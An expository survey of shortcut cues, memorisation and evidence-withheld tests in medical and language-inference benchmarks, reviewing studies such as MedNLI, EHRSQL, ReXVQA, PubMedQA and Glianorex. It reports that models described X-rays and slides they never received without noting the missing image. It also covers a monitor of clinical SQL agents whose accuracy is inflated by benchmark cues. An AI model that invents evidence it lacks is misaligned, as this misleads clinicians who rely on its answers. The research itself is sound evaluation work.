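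Herlihy and Rudinger then used the note sentences again to test three suspected habits of the clinicians. When a statement replaced a specific term in the note with a broader one, such as "antibiotic" for "clindamycin", it was true 45.2% of the time. When it offered a plausible cause, such as a drug overdose for a patient in a confused state, it was neutral 57.8% of the time. When it denied the problem or described good health, it was false 83.8% of the time. Without such habits, each figure would be about 33%.

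The instructions probably encouraged these patterns, as they did in SNLI. The worked example given to the clinicians, about diabetes, used a broader term for the true statement, a common condition for the possible one and a normal finding for the false one. MIMIC-III also contains records from intensive care, where normal results are less common than elsewhere. A model that tends to label statements containing "normal" as false has therefore partly learned something true about these patients, but it hasn't inferred anything from the note.

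Herlihy and Rudinger also divided MedNLI into easy and difficult parts with an algorithm called AFLite. In each round, AFLite trains 64 simple classifiers on random portions of the data and tests them on the rest. From the items classified correctly more than 75% of the time, it moves up to 500 with the highest rates into the easy part. It repeats this until too few such items remain. On the difficult part of the test set, the premise-blind fastText classifier fell from 63% to 40%, close to the 37% achieved there by always giving the same answer.

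That drop is partly built in, because the algorithm counts items as difficult when similar classifiers get them wrong. A version of fastText that also received the note sentence fell from 51% on the full test set to 40% on a difficult subset selected using both sentences. We can learn little about clinical inference from this, because even on the full test set that version did worse than the one without the note sentence. Some difficult items may also be mislabelled, since only one clinician labelled each pair in the final dataset.

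About 63% is therefore a more sensible baseline than 33% for any model trained on MedNLI. InferSent's 73.5% is about 40 points above guessing, but only about 11 above what a simple classifier scores from the statements alone.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions about a hospital database

EHRSQL is a benchmark of questions about the patient records in MIMIC-III. A model has to translate each question into a database query, or decline if the database does not hold the information. The database is therefore the evidence for whether a question is answerable.

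Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, as part of building a monitor that reads the steps an AI agent takes on these questions and decides when the agent should stop. A word-count model that saw only the question separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 95.5%. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because only 231 of the 6,179 questions in their training pool were unanswerable, so calling every question answerable would score 96.3%.

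The cause was a difference in how the two kinds of question were written. The unanswerable ones came from about 16 short templates that read like topic labels, with a median length of 17 characters. The answerable ones came from about 100 templates written as full questions. Song and colleagues kept all questions from one template in the same fold (one of the five portions that took turns as test data), but this could not remove the cue, because unanswerable questions from a template absent from the training data still read like topic labels.

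Song and colleagues' other checks support this reading. When they shuffled the labels, the AUC fell to between 47% and 49%. Giving the word-count model the agent's full transcript, including its queries and the database's replies, raised the AUC only from 95.5% to 96.6%. They also fine-tuned a language model on transcripts from each of five agents, cut off at each stage. Given only questions from templates it had not seen in training, the model had an AUC between 91.0% and 98.8%. For three of the five agents, its AUC was higher with the question alone than with the finished transcript, though sometimes only slightly.

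Song and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's structure helps their monitor detect unanswerable questions almost perfectly, and they expect detection to be harder in real use. A doctor who wants information the hospital doesn't record will probably type an ordinary question, and a monitor that has learned to reject three-word labels might not flag it.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

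The ReXVQA benchmark has about 696,000 questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. The questions cover, for example, whether a finding is present, where it is, or which diagnosis fits. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Asadi and colleagues used the benchmark to test how well a model could answer if it was trained on the questions and given no images.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that cannot process images. The model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the items. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set, with the images removed, for three passes. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.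 The whole experiment ran on one small computer.

Asadi and colleagues tested the model on the benchmark's public test questions and on a private test set held back by its makers. On the private set, it outscored all the leading multimodal models (which process images as well as text) in the comparison, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. It also beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its written explanations described features of films it had never received, and were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations.

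The small model was trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's own questions and could learn which kinds of option tend to be correct. The radiologists had no such practice, so the comparison does not show that the model has more knowledge of radiology. The experiment also does not identify what the model learned. Asadi and colleagues mention disease statistics, clues in the text and patterns left by the language models that generate benchmark questions, all of which would raise the same score. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in inference datasets, describes this as a general limit of such controls, because success suggests that cues exist without revealing which ones.

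### When the classifier finds nothing

A question-only classifier that scores no better than chance may be too weak to find the cue. Any one classifier gives only an upper estimate of H(Y|Q), the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, and a better classifier might lower that estimate. Feng and colleagues show that even the best question-only classifier can miss a cue, because the cue may appear only when the question and evidence are combined.

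They built two artificial versions of SNLI to show this. For one, they made three copies of every pair, gave each copy a different label and replaced the photo caption with the label's name. The statement "Animals are outdoors" then appears once as true, once as possible and once as false, so a model that sees only the statement can do no better than chance. A model that also sees the text in place of the caption finds the label there and is always right. A classifier trained on that text alone would reveal the flaw.

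The other version defeats that classifier as well. Feng and colleagues added one code word to the caption (A, C or E) and one to the statement (B, D or F), chosen so that the pair determines the label:

| | B in statement | D in statement | F in statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in caption | true | possible | false |
| C in caption | false | true | possible |
| E in caption | possible | false | true |

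Every row and column contains each label once, so neither code word predicts the label on its own. A model given both can answer every item correctly without understanding the text. Pairing each question with evidence for every answer, and each piece of evidence with questions for every answer, would not remove this kind of cue.

Real datasets don't contain code words, but Feng and colleagues found something similar in the original SNLI. BERT scored 88.28% with the caption and the statement, and 70.10% with the statement alone. Adding only the last noun of the caption to the statement raised the score to 74.6%, which closed 15% of the gap between 70.10% and a perfect score. In one example, the statement is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The training data contained several pairs in which a child smiled at a camera and the statement about crying was false, and the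 model evidently relied on them. The word "camera" may be weak evidence of a smile, but using it is very different from reading the caption, and a statement-only control would not have detected this shortcut.

Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, as an example of this problem. Its makers chose wrong answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers, many of which saw only part of the input. BERT, which saw the full input, then solved the dataset easily.

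### When the classifier succeeds

A high question-only score proves that a model could do well without the evidence, but not that a model given the evidence ignores it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) directly tested whether models ignore the evidence they are given. They compare a classifier trained on partial input to a student who has to learn a task with the relevant material removed. The student can only learn to cheat, but might have learned the task properly with all the material.

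RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, scored 91% on SNLI when fine-tuned on the full input and 70% when fine-tuned on the statements alone. The researchers then picked items that a statement-only or word-count model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the captions by hand so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the statement alone would keep its old answer. For example, the statement "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was false under the original caption, in which she was walking an ox in a green field, but true under the new one, in which she was riding the ox in the Sahara.

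They made 300 such items from SNLI, 50 for each possible change of label, and 300 more from a related task, in which a model judges whether a new sentence makes an earlier claim more or less likely. RoBERTa models given the full input got 75% and 76% right for the two directions of change in the related task, and between 76% and 90% for five of the six changes in SNLI. A simple word-based model given both sentences got only 16% of the SNLI items right, which suggests that the old cues still pointed to the old answers and that RoBERTa had overcome many of them.

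Srikanth and Rudinger summarise the results as consistently above 70%, but their figures show 42% accuracy on the 50 items whose label changed from "possible" to "true". The 95% interval runs from about 28% to 56%, well below the 91% on ordinary test items. In SNLI, an added detail is a cue for "possible", so the model may have kept treating the statement's details as unsupported even after the new caption supplied them. The model used the context most of the time, but the cues still seem to have misled it on some items, so the paper's title is too strong.

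Elazar and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion using 10 datasets and many more models. They took pairs in which a model had found a definite relation and replaced one part with the corresponding part of another item chosen at random. This should remove the relation, so a model that uses the replaced part should change its answer. On MNLI, the best statement-only model scored 61.7%, compared with 35.4% for always giving the same answer, and the fine-tuned full-input models changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, question-only models also did very well, yet the full-input models changed their answers at least 97% of the time. A high partial-input score was therefore a poor guide to how the full-input models behaved, but a low score was a better guide, since models trained on datasets with few such cues mostly did change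 their answers.

How much a model relies on a shortcut also depends on its training. Xu and Gao studied a benchmark in which a model reads the log of an AI agent playing a text game and has to find the step where it went wrong. The benchmark's makers had inserted the errors artificially, and as a result the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of 311 logs. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these logs found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no such training. Xu and Gao then filled in plausible reasoning after the error, which moved the cue without moving the error. The fine-tuned models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, while those of the models without special training fell by at most 9.

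The classifiers for MedNLI and ReXVQA learned their cues from thousands of labelled items. A general-purpose model that has never trained on those items may not have learned the cues, so its score could be lower and less inflated by them. But ReXVQA's training questions are public, and a developer may have trained a general-purpose model on them without disclosing it.

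## Language models tested with the evidence withheld

A question-only classifier shows what a newly trained model can learn from a benchmark's wording. In an *evidence-withheld test*, researchers instead run an existing model on the same items with the abstract or image removed. The test involves no training, so the model has to answer from what it already learned, which may include medical facts, the habits of question writers and the benchmark items themselves. If it scores well above chance, it doesn't need the evidence for many of the items.

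The score depends on how the researcher removes the evidence and on what happens when the model declines to answer.

### Deleting, announcing or replacing the evidence

Asadi and colleagues used silent deletion, sending each model the same instructions and question in both runs but leaving out the image in one. For VQA-RAD, the instructions told the model to act as an expert radiologist and base its answer on the visual evidence in the image, even when there was no image.

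Models often fail to mention that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open questions about images, from chest films to licence plates, and sent them without the images. All the models they tested answered more than 60% of the questions, on average, without mentioning a missing image or expressing doubt. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the figure for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, OpenAI's GPT-5 named kidney and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each gave microscopic details that fit its answer.

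A researcher can instead tell the model that the evidence is missing and ask for its best guess. The model is then less likely to describe an imaginary scan, but the runs with and without the evidence now differ in their instructions too.

The third method is to replace the evidence with something else, such as a blank image or an unrelated abstract. This keeps the input in its usual format, which matters for models that were always given an image in training. But the replacement can also affect the answer. A model may report that the image is black, or take a finding from the unrelated abstract. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) used randomly chosen abstracts for one of its comparisons.

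The runs with and without the evidence should otherwise be identical, but this is not always possible. Asadi and colleagues set GPT-5 to high reasoning effort with images but medium effort without them, because at high effort it sometimes kept generating text until it reached its output limit. They found no significant difference between the two effort levels on the datasets they checked. Their instructions also named the benchmark. In a separate check, naming it raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini-3-Pro without images on two medical benchmarks, perhaps because the model had learned patterns or even test items from those datasets in training. Scores on the same test would therefore probably have been lower without the name.

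### Refusals and unreadable answers

A careful model should request a missing X-ray instead of interpreting it, but in a test for shortcuts, a refusal hides what the model could have guessed. Asadi and colleagues therefore required an answer. The VQA-RAD instructions allowed only "Yes" or "No" for yes-or-no questions, and the multiple-choice instructions required exactly one option.

If the model may abstain, the researcher has to decide how to score its refusals. Suppose a model receives 100 yes-or-no questions without their images, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. It declines 60 and gets 26 of the other 40 right. Counting refusals as wrong gives 26%, which is far below the 50% expected from guessing and makes the benchmark look free of shortcuts. Dropping them gives 65%, but the model may have answered only the questions that were easiest to guess. Giving each refusal half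 a point, which is what a coin flip would earn on average, gives 56%. Any such score should appear with the number of refusals.

Studies handle refusals and other invalid answers in different ways. Wang and Chen counted invalid answers as wrong. The version of the radiology test *VQA-RAD* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation code, checks yes-or-no answers by exact text match, so a reply asking for the image would also count as wrong. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023), which used image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, removed three of 948 cases because OpenAI's GPT-4V refused to answer them. Removing three cases can change a score by only about 0.3 percentage points, but refusals could be much more common without the images, and removing them could then change the result substantially.

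### Clinical questions with and without their abstracts

Results tables do not always make clear whether a model received the abstract. *PubMed Reasoner* (Zhang, Liu and Murai, 2026) describes a system that searches PubMed before it answers. The paper lists PubMedQA scores of 75.20% for GPT-4o and 75.64% for Gemini-2.5-Pro under the heading "without retrieval". Readers could easily mistake these for question-only results.

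The reported input lengths, however, suggest that the model was given the abstracts. A direct call to the model used an average of 543 input tokens (words or pieces of words) per PubMedQA item, but only 90 on a multiple-choice test of clinical knowledge. PubMedQA questions are usually a single sentence, so most of the additional text was probably the abstract. The human score of 78% under the same heading also came from someone who had read the abstracts. "Without retrieval" therefore most likely means that the model did no search of its own, and the scores of about 75% do not measure how well it can answer from the question alone.

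The search system scored 78.32% with GPT-4o, slightly better than human experts according to Zhang and colleagues. But a system that searches PubMed could find the article behind a question, including the conclusion that PubMedQA's makers removed. The comparison with the human score is fair only if the developers blocked the system from retrieving that article.

Wang and Chen made a more direct comparison using systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the suitable studies on a medical question. They gathered 8,533 abstracts from Cochrane, an organisation that produces such reviews, and had GPT-4o turn each into a question with the answer "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence". They then tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini with four kinds of context:

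| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| Question and a random abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% (extrapolated) |
| Question and up to three abstracts from a PubMed search | 79.9% | 75.2% (extrapolated) |
| Question and the correct abstract | 91.6% | 93.2% (extrapolated) |

The answer was yes for 5,167 of the 8,530 questions in the GPT-5 analysis, so always answering yes would score 60.6%. Without the abstract, GPT-4o-mini did no better than this baseline, and GPT-5 beat it by about seven points.

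Both models could still partly predict the answers. GPT-4o-mini got 78% of the yes items right, 40% of the no items and 17% of the items with too little evidence, an average of 45%. GPT-5 averaged 59%. Giving the same answer every time would average 33%. GPT-4o-mini's raw accuracy doesn't show this ability because most of the correct answers were yes, and the model lost about as many points as it gained by trying to identify the others.

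The three extrapolated GPT-5 scores are less reliable than they look. Wang and Chen gave the model abstracts for only 500 questions, all of which it had previously answered incorrectly. With the correct abstract, it got 79% of them right. The 93.2% in the table comes from adding 79% of the original errors to the original score of 67.8%. This assumes that GPT-5 would still get every question right that it had answered correctly before, but an abstract can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

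Retesting only the errors also raises the score because some errors disappear simply when the model answers again. GPT-5 got 10% of the 500 questions right even when it received an irrelevant abstract. The same calculation would give 71% for the random-abstract condition, which is above the question-only score. It could not produce the 65.1% in the table, because the calculation never subtracts earlier correct answers. A sound comparison would run all the questions under every condition.

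When Wang and Chen checked 100 of the generated items by hand, 86% fully agreed with the abstract and another 6% were partly correct. A score above 90% is therefore close to the highest that these labels can support.

When given only the question, GPT-5 was 59.1% accurate for the least-cited reviews and 79.1% accurate for those with more than 100 citations. Wang and Chen suggest that models learn prominent findings more reliably in training. That seems plausible, although the answer may also be "yes" more often for well-cited reviews, which would make it easier to guess.

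In another part of the study, Wang and Chen wrongly treat answers given without evidence as reading errors. They asked GPT-4o-mini questions based on written clinical guidelines, and it correctly answered only 31.6% of those whose answer was "no". For example, it answered yes when asked whether dry needling, a treatment with thin needles, adds any benefit to physical therapy for chronic neck pain. According to the guideline, dry needling "provides no added benefit". Wang and Chen attribute such errors to difficulty with negative wording in the source text. But they describe a baseline in which the model received only the question, so the guideline's wording can't have caused the errors. The model may just be biased toward answering that treatments help.

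### Four models without the images

Asadi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro on six benchmarks. Three were medical: VQA-RAD, MicroVQA (questions about microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions with images). The other three were general tests using pictures or video frames. For each model on each benchmark, the researchers divided accuracy without images by accuracy with them. The models' average ratios were between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

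The Decoder, a technology news site, took this to mean that the images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of the models' performance. That reading can understate the images' contribution because part of any score comes from chance. Suppose a model guesses without the images and scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no set, then scores 80% with them. Its ratio is 50 / 80, or 62.5%, so the Decoder's reading would attribute only 37.5% of its performance to the images, even though all of its performance above chance came from them.

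The ratio also depends on the number of answer options. A model that guesses without the images scores 20% on five-option questions and 50% on yes-or-no questions. If it scores 80% on both with the images, its ratio is 25% for the five-option questions and 62.5% for the yes-or-no questions. VQA-RAD, for which Asadi and colleagues used 430 yes-or-no questions, will therefore tend to have a higher ratio than a five-option benchmark even if its wording reveals no more about the answers. An average of the ratio over both kinds of benchmark has no clear meaning.

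The retained share avoids this by subtracting chance from both scores. For a balanced yes-or-no set on which a model scores 80% with images, the conversion is:

| Ratio | Accuracy without images | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 50% | 0% |
| 70% | 56% | 20% |
| 80% | 64% | 47% |
| 90% | 72% | 73% |

A ratio in the 70s can therefore mean anything from a weak shortcut to a fairly strong one. A ratio of 99% is more worrying because the model is almost as accurate without the images as with them, but both accuracies could be close to chance, in which case the model would be failing either way.

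An uneven mix of labels can push the ratio of image-free to full accuracy above 100%. On the PSF-Med Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on radiology questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 15.0% on 500 yes-or-no questions from VinDr, a collection of chest X-rays. The correct answer to all 500 is yes. A coin flip, which doesn't use the images, would score 50%, so the ratio would be 333%.

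Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy gained by adding them. For yes-or-no questions, this comparison is almost uninformative, because guessing gives 50% accuracy and images can add at most another 50 points. A model that guesses without images and gets 95% right with them would count as mostly non-visual, because its 50% accuracy without images exceeds the 45-point gain. The comparison adds no information beyond the ratio, since accuracy without images exceeds the gain whenever the ratio is above 50%.

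The comparison is more informative on multiple-choice questions because random guessing scores lower. Asadi and colleagues list how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images, counts they needed for a procedure that filters out such questions. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM both have five options per question, so subtracting 20% for chance gives the following shares of accuracy retained without images.

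| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

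GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still kept more than half of their above-chance performance without images, so the central finding holds for them after the correction, though in a weaker form. The counts for Gemini-3-Pro contradict the general claim about every model and benchmark. Images more than doubled its MicroVQA score, adding 36.7 points to the 32.1% it scored without them, and also more than doubled its MedXpertQA-MM score. The counts and the general claim may come from different runs.

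On both benchmarks, the newer Gemini-3-Pro did better than Gemini-2.5-Pro with images and worse without them. This could mean that newer models make more use of images, or that Gemini-3-Pro is less likely to guess. One pair of models is not enough to establish a trend. In the test with 200 missing images, Asadi and colleagues found that, for some models, the newest version overlooked missing images more often than older versions did.

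As with question-only classifiers, these results do not show that the models ignore images when they have them. Asadi and colleagues claim only that current benchmarks often can't distinguish image reading from good guessing, not that models never use images.

Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with and without access to the image. A fluent description of a shadow on the left lung is therefore weak evidence that the model detected it in the X-ray.

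### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues compared two ways of testing GPT-5.1 without images on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, a general test of college subjects. In one, they removed the images without telling the model. In the other, they told it that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked it to give its best guess and write down its reason.

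Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model received this notice. On MMMU-Pro, the model scored higher with silent deletion in 23 subjects, higher with the notice in five, and the same in the other two. If the wording made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that when the model is told to guess, it may rely cautiously on facts and obvious clues in the question. If the prompt doesn't mention the missing image, they suggest the model may instead describe an imaginary one and, in doing so, draw on less obvious patterns from its training.

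The experiment can't confirm that explanation. The notice came with a request for a written reason, which might have affected accuracy by itself. The standard instructions still told the model to answer from the provided image, so the prompt contradicted itself. A cleaner version would ask for a reason in both conditions and remove the conflicting instruction. Testing several models would show whether the effect is specific to GPT-5.1.

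This result matters for benchmark makers, who often ask a model to guess without the image and then discard the questions it gets right. According to Asadi and colleagues, MicroVQA's developers used this approach to remove language shortcuts. GPT-5.1 still answered 43.8% of the finished benchmark correctly under silent deletion, more than twice the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A researcher looking for shortcuts should therefore try both prompts and treat the higher score as the better estimate of what the model can do without the image.

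### When the text is part of the evidence

Removing an image doesn't always remove all the evidence. Many medical image questions describe the patient's symptoms and test results, which a doctor would also use. If a question mentions sudden chest pain, a model can legitimately rule out some diagnoses without the scan, so scoring above chance doesn't mean the question is faulty.

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) classifies 286 questions by what their text contributes. In 15 of them (5.2%), the text alone is enough to answer reliably. In 131 (45.8%), the reader needs both the image and separate clinical information in the text. In the other 140 (49.0%), the text has no substantial clinical information of its own and mainly gives instructions, names the type of image or states the task.

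Image-free scores are worth reporting separately for these groups. The 140 questions with almost no clinical information in the text give the clearest test, because a high score on them would suggest that the model relied on wording cues, common diagnoses or memorised items. On the 131 that need both the image and the text, a moderate score could reflect sound use of the patient's history, but a high score would suggest that the text reveals more than the people who sorted the questions realised.

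In *JMed48k* (2026), which uses Japanese licensing examinations for several health professions, models did substantially worse on questions with images than on text-only ones. Among commercial models with similar text-only scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gap (15.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4 the largest (over 28%). This comparison can't replace a test that withholds the images, because the questions with images cover different topics and may be harder. *JMed48k* therefore tested 20 models on the same questions with and without the images.

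They sorted the results into four groups, according to whether the model answered correctly in both runs, only with the image, only without it, or in neither. They call the difference between the two accuracies the net image effect. It equals the share correct only with the image minus the share correct only without it, because the questions answered correctly in both runs cancel out.

A small net effect can hide large changes in both directions. Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions with and without the images, and it answers 40 correctly in both runs, 25 only with the image, 15 only without it and 20 in neither. Its accuracy is 65% with images and 55% without. The image coincided with 25 answers becoming right and 15 becoming wrong, but the net gain of 10 points is the same as for a model that gained ten correct answers and lost none.

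Luck contributes to these groups too, especially on yes-or-no questions. A model that reads every image perfectly but guesses at random without one would answer about half of these questions correctly both with and without the image. Those questions would wrongly appear not to need their images. Repeating the image-free test several times helps separate questions the model reliably answers from those it guessed correctly. Even reliable success without the image does not show whether the model reasoned from general medical knowledge, picked up a cue in the wording or recalled the benchmark item.

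## Separating medical knowledge from wording cues and memorised answers

To tell whether a model's answers come from medical knowledge, wording cues or memorised items, researchers change something that matters to only some of these routes:

| The model answers from | New question in the old style about a known fact | Question about an invented fact | Old question reworded to remove cues |
|---|---|---|---|
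| Medical knowledge | Still works | Fails | Still works |
| A wording cue | Still works | Still works | Fails |
| A memorised item | Fails | Fails | May fail, depending on how much of the wording changes |

A question-only classifier should also detect wording cues but mostly miss medical knowledge, because learning that one gene causes a disease does not help it predict whether the next gene does. A model can use medical knowledge on one item and wording cues or a memorised answer on another, so real results usually fall between clear success and clear failure.

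### Biology questions without their snippets

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied several of these tests to BioASQ. They used 1,519 yes-or-no questions, 1,271 from the training set of the competition's eleventh edition and 248 from the test sets of the next three editions. Each model answered with the expert-chosen snippets, with damaged versions of them, and with the question alone. The table shows the share of above-chance AUC that each model retained on BioASQ and on MNLI, the general-language inference benchmark. In MNLI, the statement takes the place of the question.

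| Model | BioASQ, question only | MNLI, statement only | BioASQ, only nouns and verbs left in the snippets | MNLI, only nouns and verbs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 26% | 95% | 44% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 77% | 51% | 89% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64% | 41% | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 27% | 92% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88% | 29% | 96% | 40% |

Without snippets, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. GPT-4o lost only about five points of AUC, which implies that it still ranked a randomly chosen question with a yes answer above one with a no answer roughly nine times out of ten.

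To look for wording cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a question-only classifier on the words and word pairs in the training-set questions. It got 64.5% of the 248 later questions right, one question fewer than always giving the more common answer (64.9%). Cues this weak could hardly explain the models' results.

The classifier did find some signal in the training set, reaching a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for yes and for no) of 0.61 in cross-validation. This involved repeatedly training on four fifths of the questions and testing on the remaining fifth. Random guessing scores about 0.5, and always giving the more common answer scores about 0.4 when two thirds of the labels are the same. The classifier may have learned that questions on certain topics usually have the answer yes, which would help less with later questions on new topics.

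The later result is also less decisive than it looks, because the paper reports accuracy for the classifier but AUC for the models. A system can pick up real information about the answers and still have lower accuracy than the constant-answer baseline, as GPT-4o-mini did on the Cochrane questions. The classifier's AUC on the later questions would have allowed a fairer comparison. With only 248 questions, the 95% interval for the classifier's accuracy is also wide, from roughly 59% to 70%.

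Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then checked whether damaging the snippets hurt the models less on questions the classifier could answer, as it should if the models and the classifier relied on the same cues. The damage clearly hurt less on those questions in only 5 of 24 combinations of model and type of damage. They checked only questions whose answer was no, which accounted for nearly all the lost accuracy because the models other than Qwen3.8-27B default to yes when the evidence gets worse. This tendency can't explain the retained AUC, so the models must have given "yes" a higher probability on the questions where it was correct.

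Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for memorisation using BioASQ's factoid questions, which ask for a short answer such as a name, because there were too few yes-or-no questions per year to compare those from before and after each model's training cut-off. Models with a known cut-off kept a similar share of their performance when the evidence was removed, whether the questions were from before or after it. Whether text from the snippets appeared in the public training data of an earlier OLMo model also made no clear difference.

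They conclude that the models most likely answered from biomedical knowledge. They reason by elimination, so the conclusion depends on how well one simple classifier can detect cues and on whether factoid questions are a good guide to yes-or-no ones. The conclusion does fit how BioASQ's experts choose questions, since they favour settled facts.

### New items with and without the old cues

The same researchers could study wording cues more directly in general-language benchmarks, where the cues are stronger. They compared MNLI with ANLI, whose writers had to write statements that fooled strong models. A classifier given only the statement scored 54.3% on MNLI but 42% to 43% on ANLI, where guessing gives about 33%.

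With every noun deleted, the systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Deleting nouns leaves many cues in place. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", one of the false statements that Gururangan and colleagues quote, becomes "A is not taking for any of her", which still contains the negation. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both benchmarks, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it answered only 400 items from each.

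MNLI is older than ANLI and widely copied, so memorisation could also have explained the gap. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote statements, following MNLI's instructions for 168 items and instructions that prohibited the best-known cues for 148. Each of the other 52 items paired sentences from two versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only items whose labels agreed.

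When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed words such as "not" and "never", every model tested that way kept more on the cue-free items (62% to 74%) than on the MNLI-style ones (42% to 59%). Memorisation can't explain an advantage on items that no model had seen, especially one that disappears when the cue words are removed.

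All eight models scored at least 93% on the intact cue-free items, so they could draw the inference without a familiar cue. The comparison between the two styles is imperfect because the cue-free statements were also longer. Most items had only one volunteer's label, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker.

### Questions about an organ that does not exist

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, invented an organ called the Glianorex so that nobody could know or have memorised the answers. A physician wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option exam questions from it. This produced 488 questions, which the same models translated into French.

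The researchers gave a range of models the questions without the textbooks. The models averaged 63.8%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Two physicians each scored 27% on 100 of the English questions. They rated the questions' quality at nearly 7 out of 7 but said they had mostly guessed.

The answer options account for much of the models' success. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with only the options, so the options alone produced 48% of its above-chance performance. The options it chose did not differ significantly in length from the others, so length was not the cue. Its written reasoning included the claim that highly specific answers are often correct in exams, and it chose one option for looking the most "constructed".

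Some real medical knowledge could still help. One question describes a man who works night shifts, exercises little, eats badly and drinks often. The correct option includes a nutritional supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol and a "circadian alignment strategy". A reader who has never heard of the organ can match these to the man's habits, so the 64% can't be attributed to wording cues alone.

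The physicians had no reason to study the options for signs of how the question writer worked, and might have scored higher if they had tried. Their score therefore doesn't show that people can't use such cues. The gap of about 37 points reflects differences in both the ability to spot cues and the effort put into looking for them.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to questions written by people, because models may leave stronger cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that their MNLI statement-only classifier scored 65.5% on the new model-written MNLI-style items, about 11 points more than on MNLI itself. But GPT-4 Turbo had no advantage on questions it had written about the Glianorex, scoring 65% on its own English questions and 69% on Claude's. The result applies most directly to benchmarks whose makers use models to write the questions, as Wang and Chen did with Cochrane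 abstracts.

Drug names often have endings that indicate their class, such as "-pril" or "-olol", and invented words can also help to separate these cues from knowledge of the drugs themselves. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes a test of Olmo 3 7B Instruct in which researchers replaced the ending of a drug's name, the rest of the name, or both with meaningless letters. For 51% to 59% of the drugs, the model answered much the same for the real name as for a made-up one. For another 12% to 18%, its answers seemed to depend on the ending. It relied more on endings for drugs that were rare in its training data. Knowing what an ending indicates is itself pharmacology, so wording cues can't always be clearly separated from medical knowledge.

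### Items written after the training cut-off

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. If it scores lower on these questions than on older ones, memorisation may have raised the older score, but the drop could have other causes.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 cases that doctors had answered in online medical communities since January 2023. Yan and colleagues compared each model's score on all the cases with its score on those posted after its training cut-off, or after its release if the cut-off was unknown. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on the newer cases, by at most 3.99 points. They take this as confirmation of widespread contamination (benchmark items in the training data).

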